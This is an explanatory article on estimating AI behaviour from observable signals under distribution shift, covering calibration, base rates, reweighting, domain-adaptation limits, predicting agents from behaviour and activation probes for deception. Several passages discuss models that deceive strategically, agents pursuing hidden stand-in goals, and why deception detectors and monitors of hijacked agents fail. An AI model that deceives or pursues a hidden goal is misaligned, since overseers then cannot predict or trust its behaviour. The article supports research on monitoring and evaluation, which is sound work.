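# Inferring unmeasured AI behaviour from observable signals under distribution shift

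## Signals, unmeasured behaviours and changed settings

Developers and users of AI systems often need to know something about a system's behaviour that nobody has measured, such as whether a particular answer is correct, how often a chatbot deceives people, or how a model would score on a test it hasn't taken. They usually estimate it from something they can observe. A model's stated confidence may indicate whether its answer is right, and the wording of a reply may indicate that it is deceptive. The observable thing is called the signal, written X, and the behaviour or trait of interest is called the target property, written Y.

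To estimate a behaviour from a signal, an analyst first collects cases in which both are known. These reference data might consist of ten thousand chatbot answers, each with the model's confidence score (X) and an expert's verdict on whether the answer was correct (Y). The analyst uses these pairs to fit a predictor, anything from a simple threshold to a large trained model, that estimates Y from X. In deployment only X is observed, so the analyst applies the predictor on the assumption that X and Y still occur together as they did in the reference data. Any difference between the two settings in how X and Y occur together is a distribution shift.

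### Why nobody records the property

Behaviour often goes unmeasured because measuring it costs too much. *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, a paper on medical testing, describes a risk score as a substitute for a patient's true status when that status is too slow, difficult or expensive to establish. AI developers have the same problem with labels. In the training set-up of *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a cheap labeller usually prefers the deceptive replies, and a more discerning labeller costs more. The more discerning labeller therefore judges only the replies that a lie detector flags as suspicious.

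Privacy also limits what can be measured. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied how often OpenAI's models misbehave in ChatGPT. They used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used to improve models, and they excluded Temporary Chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and traffic from other companies' software. They acknowledge that their rates describe only the remaining conversations.

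Sometimes the outcome has not happened yet. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a software company that wants to know how many hours of work an AI assistant will save over the next six months, but has to decide on the assistant now. An unreleased model is the extreme case, since it has no user conversations to check.

More money or time would not be enough to settle which replies are deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome, so labelling a reply as deceptive means making a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. For example, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may just be producing a trained response, without trying to make Alice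 believe anything. A model instructed to play a dishonest character is just as hard to classify. Researchers can vary the scenario to check whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes, but each case needs real investigation. They can also settle for labelling only statements that the model itself believes to be false. Smith and colleagues think this helps but runs into similar problems, because a prompt can change what a model believes as well as what it says. The Y column in reference data on deception is therefore partly guesswork, and a predictor that matches it perfectly may have learned to predict something other than deception.

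### One reply, a rate, or a whole model

The target property may belong to a single interaction. For example, a company that runs a content filter may want to predict from a user's prompt whether the model's reply will break its safety policy, so that it can reject the prompt. Each row of its reference data pairs one prompt with one outcome.

The target may also be a rate over many interactions. Williams and colleagues wanted to know, before a new model's release, what share of its replies would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on the overall rates, so no single reply matters much.

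The target may also be a trait of a whole model, such as the benchmark accuracy of a language model that a company has not yet trained. The signals are then the planned computing power, amount of training data and number of parameters, and each row of the reference data describes an earlier model.

The amount of evidence in a study depends on the unit of analysis. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, a large sample for questions about single replies. But the conversations came from four deployments, so for testing how well such forecasts carry over to the next model, the sample size is four.

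Knowledge at one level also transfers poorly to another. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, two more depend on both conditions together, and the last two fail in no simple pattern. The shared average is nearly useless to a passenger about to travel into foggy mountains. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on a mathematics competition is little help in predicting whether it will solve a given problem, even a very easy one. Conversely, a predictor can be wrong about many single replies and still get the overall rate of bad replies right, if the bad replies it misses are about as numerous as the good ones it wrongly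 flags.

Researchers in predictable AI, a field named after the 2023 paper, treat all of these as versions of one problem. An AI system performs a task, such as driving or answering a question, and a separate predictor anticipates whether the result will be correct, safe or otherwise acceptable. The predictor need not be able to perform the task itself. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer systems whose failures they can foresee, though it notes that a system that always fails is also perfectly predictable.

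### Three ways a setting can change

Methodologists in the social sciences and medicine have long called the worry about changed settings "external validity". Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, define it as whether evidence extends to the populations, circumstances, time periods and workflows in which people will use a system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly describes safety testing as an inference from test performance to behaviour under conditions that the test did not include. The inference needs enough test cases, test inputs that resemble those in deployment, and a result that does not depend on the particular items in the test.

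Statisticians sort the possible changes by asking which part of the relationship between X and Y stays put. Write p for probabilities in the reference data and q for probabilities in deployment. The joint distribution of signal and property splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the chance of the property given the signal, and p(x | y) is the chance of the signal given the property.

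Under covariate shift, q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y | x) = p(y | x). The mix of inputs changes, but the chance of the property for any given input stays the same. Suppose an assistant errs on 5% of coding questions and 20% of legal ones, and the signal is the topic. Its error rate is 6.5% at a software company where 90% of questions are about code and the rest are legal, and 18.5% at a law firm with the reverse mix. A predictor from the software company still gives the right chance of error for each question at the law firm, but the software company's overall error rate no longer applies.

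Under label shift, q(y) differs from p(y) while q(x | y) = p(x | y). The property becomes more or less common but produces the same signals when it occurs. For example, deception might occur in one reply out of ten in a test that provokes it, and in one out of a thousand in ordinary use. This is label shift if deceptive replies show the same signs in both settings, whether in their wording or in the internal activations read by a small classifier called an activation probe. A suspicious-looking reply is still much less likely to be deceptive where deception is rare, so p(y | x) differs between the two settings.

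Concept shift is a change in the relationship between the signals x and the property y. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines it strictly as either a change in p(y | x) while the distribution of the signals stays the same, or a change in p(x | y) while the frequency of the property stays the same. In deployed AI the frequencies usually change as well, and concept shift can be recognised in practice by a change in both conditional probabilities. For example, according to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, language models were becoming better at stating how likely they were to be right, until fine-tuning on human preferences made those statements markedly less accurate, so that the same stated confidence corresponded to a different chance of being correct.

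Which shift to expect depends partly on the direction of causation. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) passes on a rule of thumb: covariate shift suits cases where the signal helps to cause the property, as a question's topic helps to cause an error, and label shift suits cases where the property causes the signal, as a disease causes symptoms. The two categories can overlap: if the signal determined the property with certainty, a change only in how common the property is would meet both definitions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) therefore adds a condition to separate them.

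An example from Lipton and colleagues shows why the choice matters. A hospital trains a pneumonia predictor on X-rays from a year in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, the predictor classifies 5% of patients as having pneumonia. Under covariate shift, the hospital can keep trusting the predictor's probability for each X-ray. Under label shift, it should suspect that the true rate is above 5%, because a predictor trained on data in which pneumonia was rare tends to classify uncertain cases as healthy. The same X-rays are consistent with both assumptions, so the hospital cannot correct its estimate without assuming something about what has stayed constant.

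### Ranking, calibration and base rates

Researchers mainly use two measures to assess predictors, each for a different quality. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. Across all pairs of one case with the property and one without, it is the share in which the predictor gives the case with the property the higher score. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies AUROC to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, by measuring how often an agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed.

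Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A perfectly calibrated agent completes 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort tasks into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the success rate, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more tasks.

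AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all of a predictor's probabilities leaves its AUROC unchanged but halves its estimate of the overall rate. Conversely, a predictor that assigns the average rate to every case estimates the overall rate correctly but cannot rank the cases.

A well-documented case from medicine shows that a model can rank patients well by risk and still overestimate the risk itself. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of the ten-year risk of heart disease, which other researchers had compared on two million British patients. The AUROCs were 0.771 and 0.776, so the models ranked patients almost equally well. But the model with the slightly higher AUROC overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, that model would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other, which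 was well calibrated, would have selected 110.

A common cause of such errors is a change in the base rate, or how common the property is. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a predictor developed where an event is frequent may overestimate risk where it is rarer. However, the error doesn't always follow the change in base rate. In another of their cases, a model came from hospitals where 31% of patients had coronary artery disease, and doctors in Innsbruck tried it on a group in which 44% did. It still overestimated the risk, so something besides the base rate must have differed.

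Base rates matter even more when a predictor gives yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a detector catches 80% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The table shows its results on 100,000 replies at three base rates of deception.

| Base rate of deception | Deceptive replies | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 900 | 90% |
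| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 999 | 7% |

The detector is the same in every row. Honest replies outnumber deceptive ones by so much in the last row that 1% of them swamps the true catches. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula. With base rate π, true-positive rate T (here 0.8) and false-positive rate F (here 0.01), the share of flags that are right, known as precision, is

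precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

AUROC does not depend on π, because it compares one deceptive reply with one honest reply regardless of how many there are of each. For this detector, false flags outnumber correct ones once the base rate falls below about 1.2%. At the top of the table, the share of flagged replies is a tolerable estimate of how common deception is, at 8.9% against a true 10%. At the bottom, it is about eleven times too high, at 1.1% against a true 0.1%.

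Whether 7% is good enough depends on what a flag triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag leads to a phone call confirming a large bank transfer, but not if it blocks routine calls. It recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, because people rarely know the true one. Current practice falls well short of this. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied the share.

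The table also assumes that the 80% and the 1% stay fixed while the base rate changes, which is pure label shift. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* notes that medical statisticians get this constancy only by assuming that disease status alone affects the test result. The equivalent assumption seldom holds in real deployments, because some honest behaviour looks more suspicious than the rest and its share varies from place to place. When Abbasi and colleagues held the rate of attacks at 2% and changed only the mix of harmless sessions, the precision of one detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 ranged from 4% to 12%.

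## What reference data can determine about a new setting

A developer who knows how the mix of inputs has changed can sometimes correct for the change without new labels. Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 chats with a company's chatbot as containing an error or not. Of these chats, 90% were short and 10% were long. The chatbot made an error in 2% of the short chats and 20% of the long ones, or 3.8% overall. The company plans to offer the chatbot to new customers, whose chats are 40% short and 60% long. If the error rate at each length stays the same, the chatbot will make an error in 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8% of the new customers' chats.

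### Reweighting the reference data

This calculation is a simple case of importance weighting. Each reference case counts for more or less according to how common its kind is in deployment, with a weight of

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

As before, p refers to the reference data and q to deployment. Short chats get a weight of 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44 and long chats get 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. The weighted error rate of the 1,000 labelled chats is 12.8%. This correction is right under covariate shift because q(y | x) = p(y | x), so the ratio of the joint probabilities q(x, y) / p(x, y) reduces to q(x) / p(x). The company only has to count how many of the new chats are long. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) traces the method to a paper Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in 2000.

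*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) states the two conditions the method depends on. The reference data must cover every kind of input that occurs in deployment, and the relationship between the weighted signal and everything else must be the same in both settings. If the new customers upload spreadsheets and no reference chat contained one, no weighting can correct for that. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) relies on the same conditions to estimate how a language model would score on a particular deployment's mix of tasks.

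Even when both conditions hold, reweighting makes an estimate noisier. In the example, 100 long chats carry 60% of the total weight, so a few unlucky errors among them move the result a lot. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for biased samples, uses as a diagnostic:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

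For the chats this is 1,000² / 3,778, or about 265. By this measure, the 1,000 labels are about as informative as 265 labels from the new customers' chats.

The formula is only a rule of thumb. It treats the weights as unrelated to the outcome, but here the heavily weighted chats are also the ones with the most errors. A direct calculation for this example shows that the 1,000 labels are worth about 190 fresh ones. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that ignoring the quantity being estimated can introduce a substantial error, but still finds the measure useful when many quantities could be of interest. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) object that the derivation takes so many shortcuts that they find it hard to call the result even a reasonable approximation.

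The standard error of the 12.8% estimate is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the original 3.8% estimate. It would have been 1.1 points if the company had chosen 500 short and 500 long chats for its experts to read. So it helps to guess early which inputs will matter later.

Analysts who can't collect more labels sometimes raise the weights to a power between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). With a power of one half, the effective sample size in the example rises to about 714, but the estimated error rate falls to 7.2%, well below the 12.8% that the new mix implies. This makes more sense for fitting a predictor, where a little bias may do less harm than a lot of noise. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* argues that choosing a single power ignores the uncertainty about which is best, and averages over several instead.

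### When the error rate itself has changed

Now suppose the new customers ask harder questions in their long chats, and the chatbot gets 30% of these wrong instead of 20%. The true error rate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 30% = 18.8%, but the reweighted estimate is still 12.8%. More reference labels would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. More unlabelled chats from the new customers may not help either, because chat lengths would be the same whether the error rate on long chats was 20% or 30%.

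In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kinds, together with the stated assumptions, would allow only one value for it. The new customers' error rate is identifiable if the analyst assumes that the link between length and errors has stayed the same, but not without that assumption or another to replace it.

The link often changes because the analyst has left out a relevant variable. Suppose the chatbot errs in 50% of long chats with an uploaded document and in 10% of long chats without one. A quarter of the long reference chats had an upload, which gives the overall 20%. Half of the new customers' long chats have one, which gives 30%. The chance of an error given length alone has changed, even though the chance given both length and uploads is the same as before. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that leaving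 out a relevant variable can bias both the weights and any model of the outcome that an analyst combines with them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* points out that weighting on users' attributes has the same weakness, since it accounts for a change in who the users are but not for a change in how active otherwise similar users have become.

If the company logs uploads, it can weight on them too. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, in general, an analyst may replace the full input with a summary if the summary contains everything in the input that bears on the property. Length alone does not meet this condition in the example, and nobody can confirm from unlabelled data that a longer list of variables does.

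An analyst who doubts the assumption can still report a range. If the error rate in short chats stays at 2%, and the rate in long chats has changed by a factor of at most 1.5 in either direction, the overall rate lies between 8.8% and 18.8%. With no limit on the change in long chats, the range is 0.8% to 60.8%. The factor of 1.5 has to come from another source, such as experience with earlier groups of customers. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* similarly turns an assumed strength of the missing variables into bounds on how well a language model will perform.

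### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They consider a classifier that assigns a label y to each input x, such as a detector that labels replies as deceptive or honest. The analyst knows the full reference distribution, p(x, y), and the distribution of inputs in deployment, q(x), but has no deployment labels. Without further assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy in deployment is identifiable if and only if the available information determines q(y | x), the probability of each label given the input.

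If only one q(y | x) fits, the analyst can compute any classifier's accuracy by averaging over the inputs.

For the other direction, suppose that two versions of q(y | x), A and B, both fit everything the analyst knows but differ on some deployment inputs. Suppose also that a detector answers "honest" wherever deception is more likely under A than under B, and "deceptive" wherever it is more likely under B. On every input where A and B differ, this detector is more likely to be wrong if A is true than if B is, so its error rate differs between the two cases. Because the analyst has the same data in both cases, any method must return the same estimate of the error rate for both and be wrong in at least one.

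The optimal predictor is q(y | x) itself, which gives the correct probability of every label for every input. So estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is in general as hard as finding the optimal predictor. This is surprising because checking an answer usually seems easier than producing it. The theorem need not apply to a particular classifier if the analyst knows something about how it makes its mistakes.

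Every method for estimating accuracy without labels must therefore fail on some kinds of shift. Garg and colleagues say this is true of their own method, average thresholded confidence, which counts how often a model's confidence exceeds a threshold. In their example, signals are drawn from two overlapping bell curves, one for each label, and the proportions of the two curves then change. For every classifier, assuming covariate shift gives a different error rate from assuming label shift.

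The same thing happens with a simpler signal. Suppose 10% of the replies in the reference data are deceptive, and that 80% of deceptive replies and 10% of honest ones look suspicious. Suspicious replies then make up 17% of the reference data, but they make up 45% of replies in deployment. The analyst wants to know how often a detector that flags every suspicious reply is wrong.

| Assumption | Deceptive replies in deployment | Detector's error rate |
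|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: suspicious replies are as likely to be deceptive as before | 22.5% | 25% |
| Label shift: deceptive replies look suspicious as often as before | 50% | 15% |

Both rows fit the data perfectly. To choose between them, an analyst has to know why suspicious replies have become more common. For instance, if the model now deceives people more often but words its deceptive and honest replies as it did before, the second row is correct.

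### A bound on the error, with one hidden term

If the exact error rate is out of reach, perhaps an analyst can at least find an upper limit. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a well-known one. Let H be the set of prediction rules under consideration and h any rule in it. Write ε_S(h) for its error rate in the reference data (the "source") and ε_T(h) for its error rate in deployment (the "target"). Apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows,

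ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d + λ

The divergence d measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings, as judged by disagreements between rules in H. Each pair of rules has a disagreement rate in each setting, and d is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates across the two settings that any single rule in H achieves.

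The proof compares h with h\*, the rule that achieves this lowest total. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½ d more often in deployment than in the reference data. In the reference data, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

An analyst can estimate ε_S(h) from the reference labels. The analyst can also estimate the divergence d from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell reference inputs from deployment inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger d is. But λ includes an error rate in deployment, so the analyst cannot compute it without deployment labels. A small λ means that a single rule works in both settings, which is what the analyst wants to know. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) notes that a competing bound from 2009 also contains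 a term that its users cannot estimate and have to assume is small.

The bound can also be very loose. In the chat example, suppose the possible rules are to predict an error in every chat, in none, in long ones only, or in short ones only. The rule "no errors" has an error rate of 3.8% in the reference data. Long chats go from 10% to 60% of the total, so ½ d is 50 points. If the link between length and errors hasn't changed, λ is 3.8 + 12.8 = 16.6 points. The bound is then 70.4%, while the rule's true error rate in the new setting is 12.8%. The bound is this high because it must also cover much worse shifts. If the chatbot got every long chat wrong in the new setting, the rule "no errors" would be wrong 60.8% of the time, and the bound would be 64.4%. The bound is therefore more useful for showing which conditions matter than for estimating a particular system's error rate.

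Using the unlabelled data more cleverly doesn't remove the hidden term. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that covariate shift doesn't guarantee successful learning when combined with only a small divergence or only a small λ. In one of the paper's examples, inputs are points on a line. Reference points, all labelled 0, alternate at tiny intervals with deployment points, all labelled 1. No threshold on the line separates the two sets of inputs well, so the divergence can be made as small as one likes. Each point's label is fixed, so covariate shift holds. Yet the best threshold rule for the reference data is wrong on nearly every deployment point.

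The example is artificial, but it bears on language models because almost no two prompts are exactly alike. If the signal is a prompt's full text, the same value will almost never appear in both the reference data and deployment. The assumption that each prompt keeps its chance of producing an error is then compatible with almost any pattern of labels, so it guarantees very little. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* also constructs pairs of tasks that look the same to the learner, where reweighting greatly improves the predictor in one and badly damages it in the other.

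Analysts therefore face a trade-off in choosing what to weight on. A coarse signal such as length makes the weights easy to estimate but may leave out an important variable. A very detailed signal leaves out less, but the settings then overlap little and the weights become extreme.

### Letting a few features change together with the label

Covariate shift and label shift each hold one conditional probability fixed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a weaker assumption called sparse joint shift. The label and a small set of features may change together in any way, as long as the remaining features keep the same distribution given the label and the changed features. If I is the set of changed features, which has at most m members, the condition is

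q(other features | features in I, y) = p(other features | features in I, y)

The motivating example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, departures have risen in some states and fallen in others, but the departing customers in each state look much as they did before. Label shift is the special case in which I is empty. Covariate shift is also a special case if only a few features have changed.

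Under this assumption, unlabelled data can reveal the higher error rate in long chats. Suppose users complain after 50% of wrong answers in long chats and 10% of right ones. In the reference data, 20% of long chats contain an error and 18% end in a complaint. If the error rate rises to 30% and users complain as readily as before, the share of complaints rises to 22%, and the company can infer the new error rate from that share. But complaints would also reach 22% if the error rate stayed at 20% and users became less patient, complaining after 70% of wrong answers and still 10% of right ones.

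Chen and colleagues work out when the data can rule out such rival explanations. Suppose the features in I have changed, and a rival explanation attributes the change to some other set J of at most m features. The condition is that the features in neither set have linearly independent distributions for the different labels, which means that no label's distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. With two labels, right and wrong, these features must be distributed differently after right answers than after wrong ones. The condition must hold for every possible J and every combination of values of the features in I and J. If it does, only one joint distribution of features and labels fits the deployment data.

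The shift also has to be sparse. If more than half of the features may have changed, I and J can together cover every feature and leave nothing to compare. The chat example fails this condition because it has only two features, length and complaints. One explanation attributes the shift to length and the other to complaints, so no third feature remains to compare. The company would have to know in advance that complaining habits were stable, or find more signals that errors affect.

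Chen and colleagues estimate performance by reweighting the reference data to match the unlabelled deployment data, using weights that depend on the label and at most m features. They tested this on COVID-19 test records. In the reference data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. They then raised the rates to 50% for younger people and 80% for older ones. The accuracy of a model that predicted test results changed by 15.5 percentage points. Their method estimated a change of 16.7 points, compared with 26.3 for a method that assumes label shift and 1.6 for one that assumes covariate shift.

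They built this shift to satisfy their own assumption, which gave their method an advantage. The advantage was smaller on three datasets with natural shifts between US states or between years. The better of the method's two versions had a typical error of 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the label-shift method and 3.4 to 5.2 for the covariate-shift method. On one dataset, the other version did slightly worse than the label-shift method. The error often grew when more features changed at once. The approach is attractive for spreadsheets with a dozen meaningful columns but harder to apply to free text, where it isn't obvious what the features are or why only a few of them should change.

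### Predicting what an agent will choose

The methods so far treat the AI system as a source of statistics. If the system is an agent that pursues a goal, we might predict it better by inferring from its behaviour what it is trying to achieve and how it expects the world to respond. People often predict one another this way, even in situations they have never seen the other person face. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives mathematical limits on such predictions.

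Bellot and colleagues describe an agent by a world model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on some of the others and on unobserved factors. The model gives the probability of each outcome and the result of any intervention that fixes a variable at a chosen value from outside. The agent makes the decisions that, according to its world model, maximise the average value of a utility Y, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent only has to behave as if it used these equations, and Bellot and colleagues don't claim that the equations exist inside the machine.

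The assumption that the agent is competent is called grounding. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision it could make there, its world model gives the true probabilities of all the observed variables. An observer who sees what happens after each decision therefore knows what a grounded agent expects in that environment and can predict its choices.

Predicting an agent's choices is harder in a changed environment, because several world models may fit the same observations. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in the new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative would be better under every world model that fits. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Weak predictability could be enough for safety if the ruled-out decision is the dangerous one.

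Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for weak predictability when an intervention sets some variables Z to the values z. In the simplest version, utility is either 0 or 1 and the agent has no other information about its situation. Write P_d for the probabilities that the observer has recorded when the agent makes decision d. The observer can rule out a decision d\* if and only if, for some alternative d,

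P_d(z, Y = 1) − P_d\*(z, Y = 1) − (1 − P_d\*(z)) > 0

The left side is the lowest possible value of the agent's preference gap, which is the expected utility of d minus that of d\*. The first two terms come from cases in which Z already had the value z without any intervention, so the observer knows how each decision turned out. In the remaining cases, nobody has seen what would happen if Z were changed to z. The agent's world model could predict that d would always fail there and d\* would always succeed, so the last term subtracts the whole share of such cases under d\*. The rarer the new situation was in the original environment, the harder the condition is to meet. When it fails for a pair of decisions, Bellot and colleagues can construct two world models that fit all the observations but rank the decisions in opposite orders.

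They illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The outcome Y is 1 if the treatment works. It also depends on the patient's blood pressure Z, which is recorded as 0 or 1. The company wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that sets Z to 1. The table shows five equally common types of patient. A patient's type is hidden, but each world model specifies what would happen to patients of each type.

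| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual outcome, treatment 0 / 1 | Outcome with Z set to 1, model A: treatment 0 / 1 | Outcome with Z set to 1, model B: treatment 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Success rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

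The observed data don't determine which treatment the AI will choose for patients on the new drug. It will choose treatment 1 if its world model is A, and treatment 0 if its world model is B. Both models agree with every observation, and differ only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose Z nobody has yet changed. An observer might still confidently expect the AI to choose treatment 1, because in the data it works for 60% of patients, against 40% for treatment 0. Among patients whose Z is already 1, it works for all, against half for treatment 0.

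By the theorem, the preference gap in favour of treatment 1 could be as low as 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 could be as low as 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Neither lower limit is above zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. With the behavioural data, the advantage that the AI sees in treatment 1 lies between −0.4 and 0.8, a narrower range than the −1 to 1 possible without any observations.

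The observer can predict even less if nobody knows what the change will be. Suppose the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different in the new hospital. Bellot and colleagues prove that the lowest possible gap is then −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the observer has recorded, so the observer cannot use past behaviour to predict what the agent will do. Some information about the new setting helps. If both the AI and the observer know that Z will be 1 for 90% of the new patients, instead of 40%, the lower limits for patients with Z = 1 are −0.55 and −1. These limits are conservative, so the agent may be more predictable than they imply.

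Observing the agent in several environments can also narrow the range of possible preference gaps. Suppose the planned change will fix two variables at values that occur together in 10% of the original cases. The range is then 1.8 wide. If an observer has also watched the agent in an environment where someone had already fixed the first variable, and where the second took the required value in half of the cases, the range shrinks to 1.0. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding environments in which someone has already made part of the planned change never makes the limits worse, provided that the agent is grounded in them too. For a developer, this suggests choosing tests that each reproduce some aspect of deployment, instead of repeating similar tests.

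Some traits cannot be inferred from behaviour even when the setting stays the same. Under one definition, an agent is fair if it expects the same outcome for a person as it would if that person had belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that the values of the difference between these two expected outcomes that are consistent with the agent's behaviour always span a range of width 1 that includes zero. An observer can therefore never establish from behaviour alone that the agent means to be unfair, or that it is close to fair.

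### How well the assumptions fit real systems

All of this assumes a competent agent that always picks what it expects to be best. Grounding is most plausible for a system that has learned by trial and error in the environment where the observer watched it, and much less plausible for a chatbot just connected to unfamiliar software. The proofs also require the agent to make every possible decision at least occasionally, since an observer who never sees a decision can't know what the agent expects from it.

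Bellot and colleagues relax these assumptions in turn. If the medical AI's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are), the lower limits fall from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88. If the agent notices only large differences in utility, the observer needs a larger gap before ruling anything out.

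A hidden goal is a more serious problem. Training may have taught the agent to pursue a stand-in for the intended utility, such as its own measure of a patient's health. If the stand-in is positive in at least 90% of the cases where the intended measure is positive, the limits are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the two are related, the limits are −1 and the observations do not help predict the agent's behaviour. This matters for safety because people most want to predict how an AI will behave in a new setting when it has the wrong goal.

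Other departures from the theory's assumptions are harder to repair. The equations allow no feedback loops, and Bellot and colleagues warn that their limits may be unreliable where feedback is important, as it often is for an agent whose actions change what it sees next. The theory also assumes unlimited observations. Finally, a developer may train a system never to take certain harmful actions, whatever their expected utility, and such a system isn't maximising expected utility.

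Dropping the assumptions of competence and optimality makes prediction harder, so the negative results are more robust than the positive ones. If an observer can't rule out a dangerous action by a perfectly competent agent with a known goal, watching a less orderly agent for the same length of time won't rule it out either. But the limits describe the worst case, because they allow for every world model that fits the data, including ones that no realistic training process would produce. Model B may be one of these, and an observer with good reason to think so could still predict treatment 1.

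An observer who knows how the variables affect one another can rule out some of the strange models. Bellot and colleagues show that the range narrows, for example, if the observer knows that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and the outcome once a third, recorded variable is taken into account. An observer could also ask a language model what it would do, but Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because a system may not do what it says it will.

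## Reading a hidden property from a model's internal activations

A developer who runs a language model can observe its activations as well as its behaviour. Activations are the numbers the model computes for every token (a word or part of a word) at each of its layers, and they may carry information that the reply doesn't show. An activation probe uses them to infer a target property, such as whether a reply is deceptive.

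### How to build a probe

The developer first collects labelled transcripts. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used 231 role-play conversations in which a model had an opportunity to lie. Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled 172 of the replies deceptive and 59 honest. Yoo and Skapars left out 140 more that it labelled ambiguous.

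The developer then runs each transcript through the model and saves the activations from one layer. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which produces 4,096 numbers per token. A reply of 200 tokens gives 200 such lists, and a longer reply gives more. Because the classifier needs an input of fixed size, the developer pools the lists into one, most simply by averaging. If a₁ to a_S are the activations for the S tokens of a reply, the pooled activation is

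ā = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_S) / S

A logistic regression turns this list into a probability:

p = σ(w · ā + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

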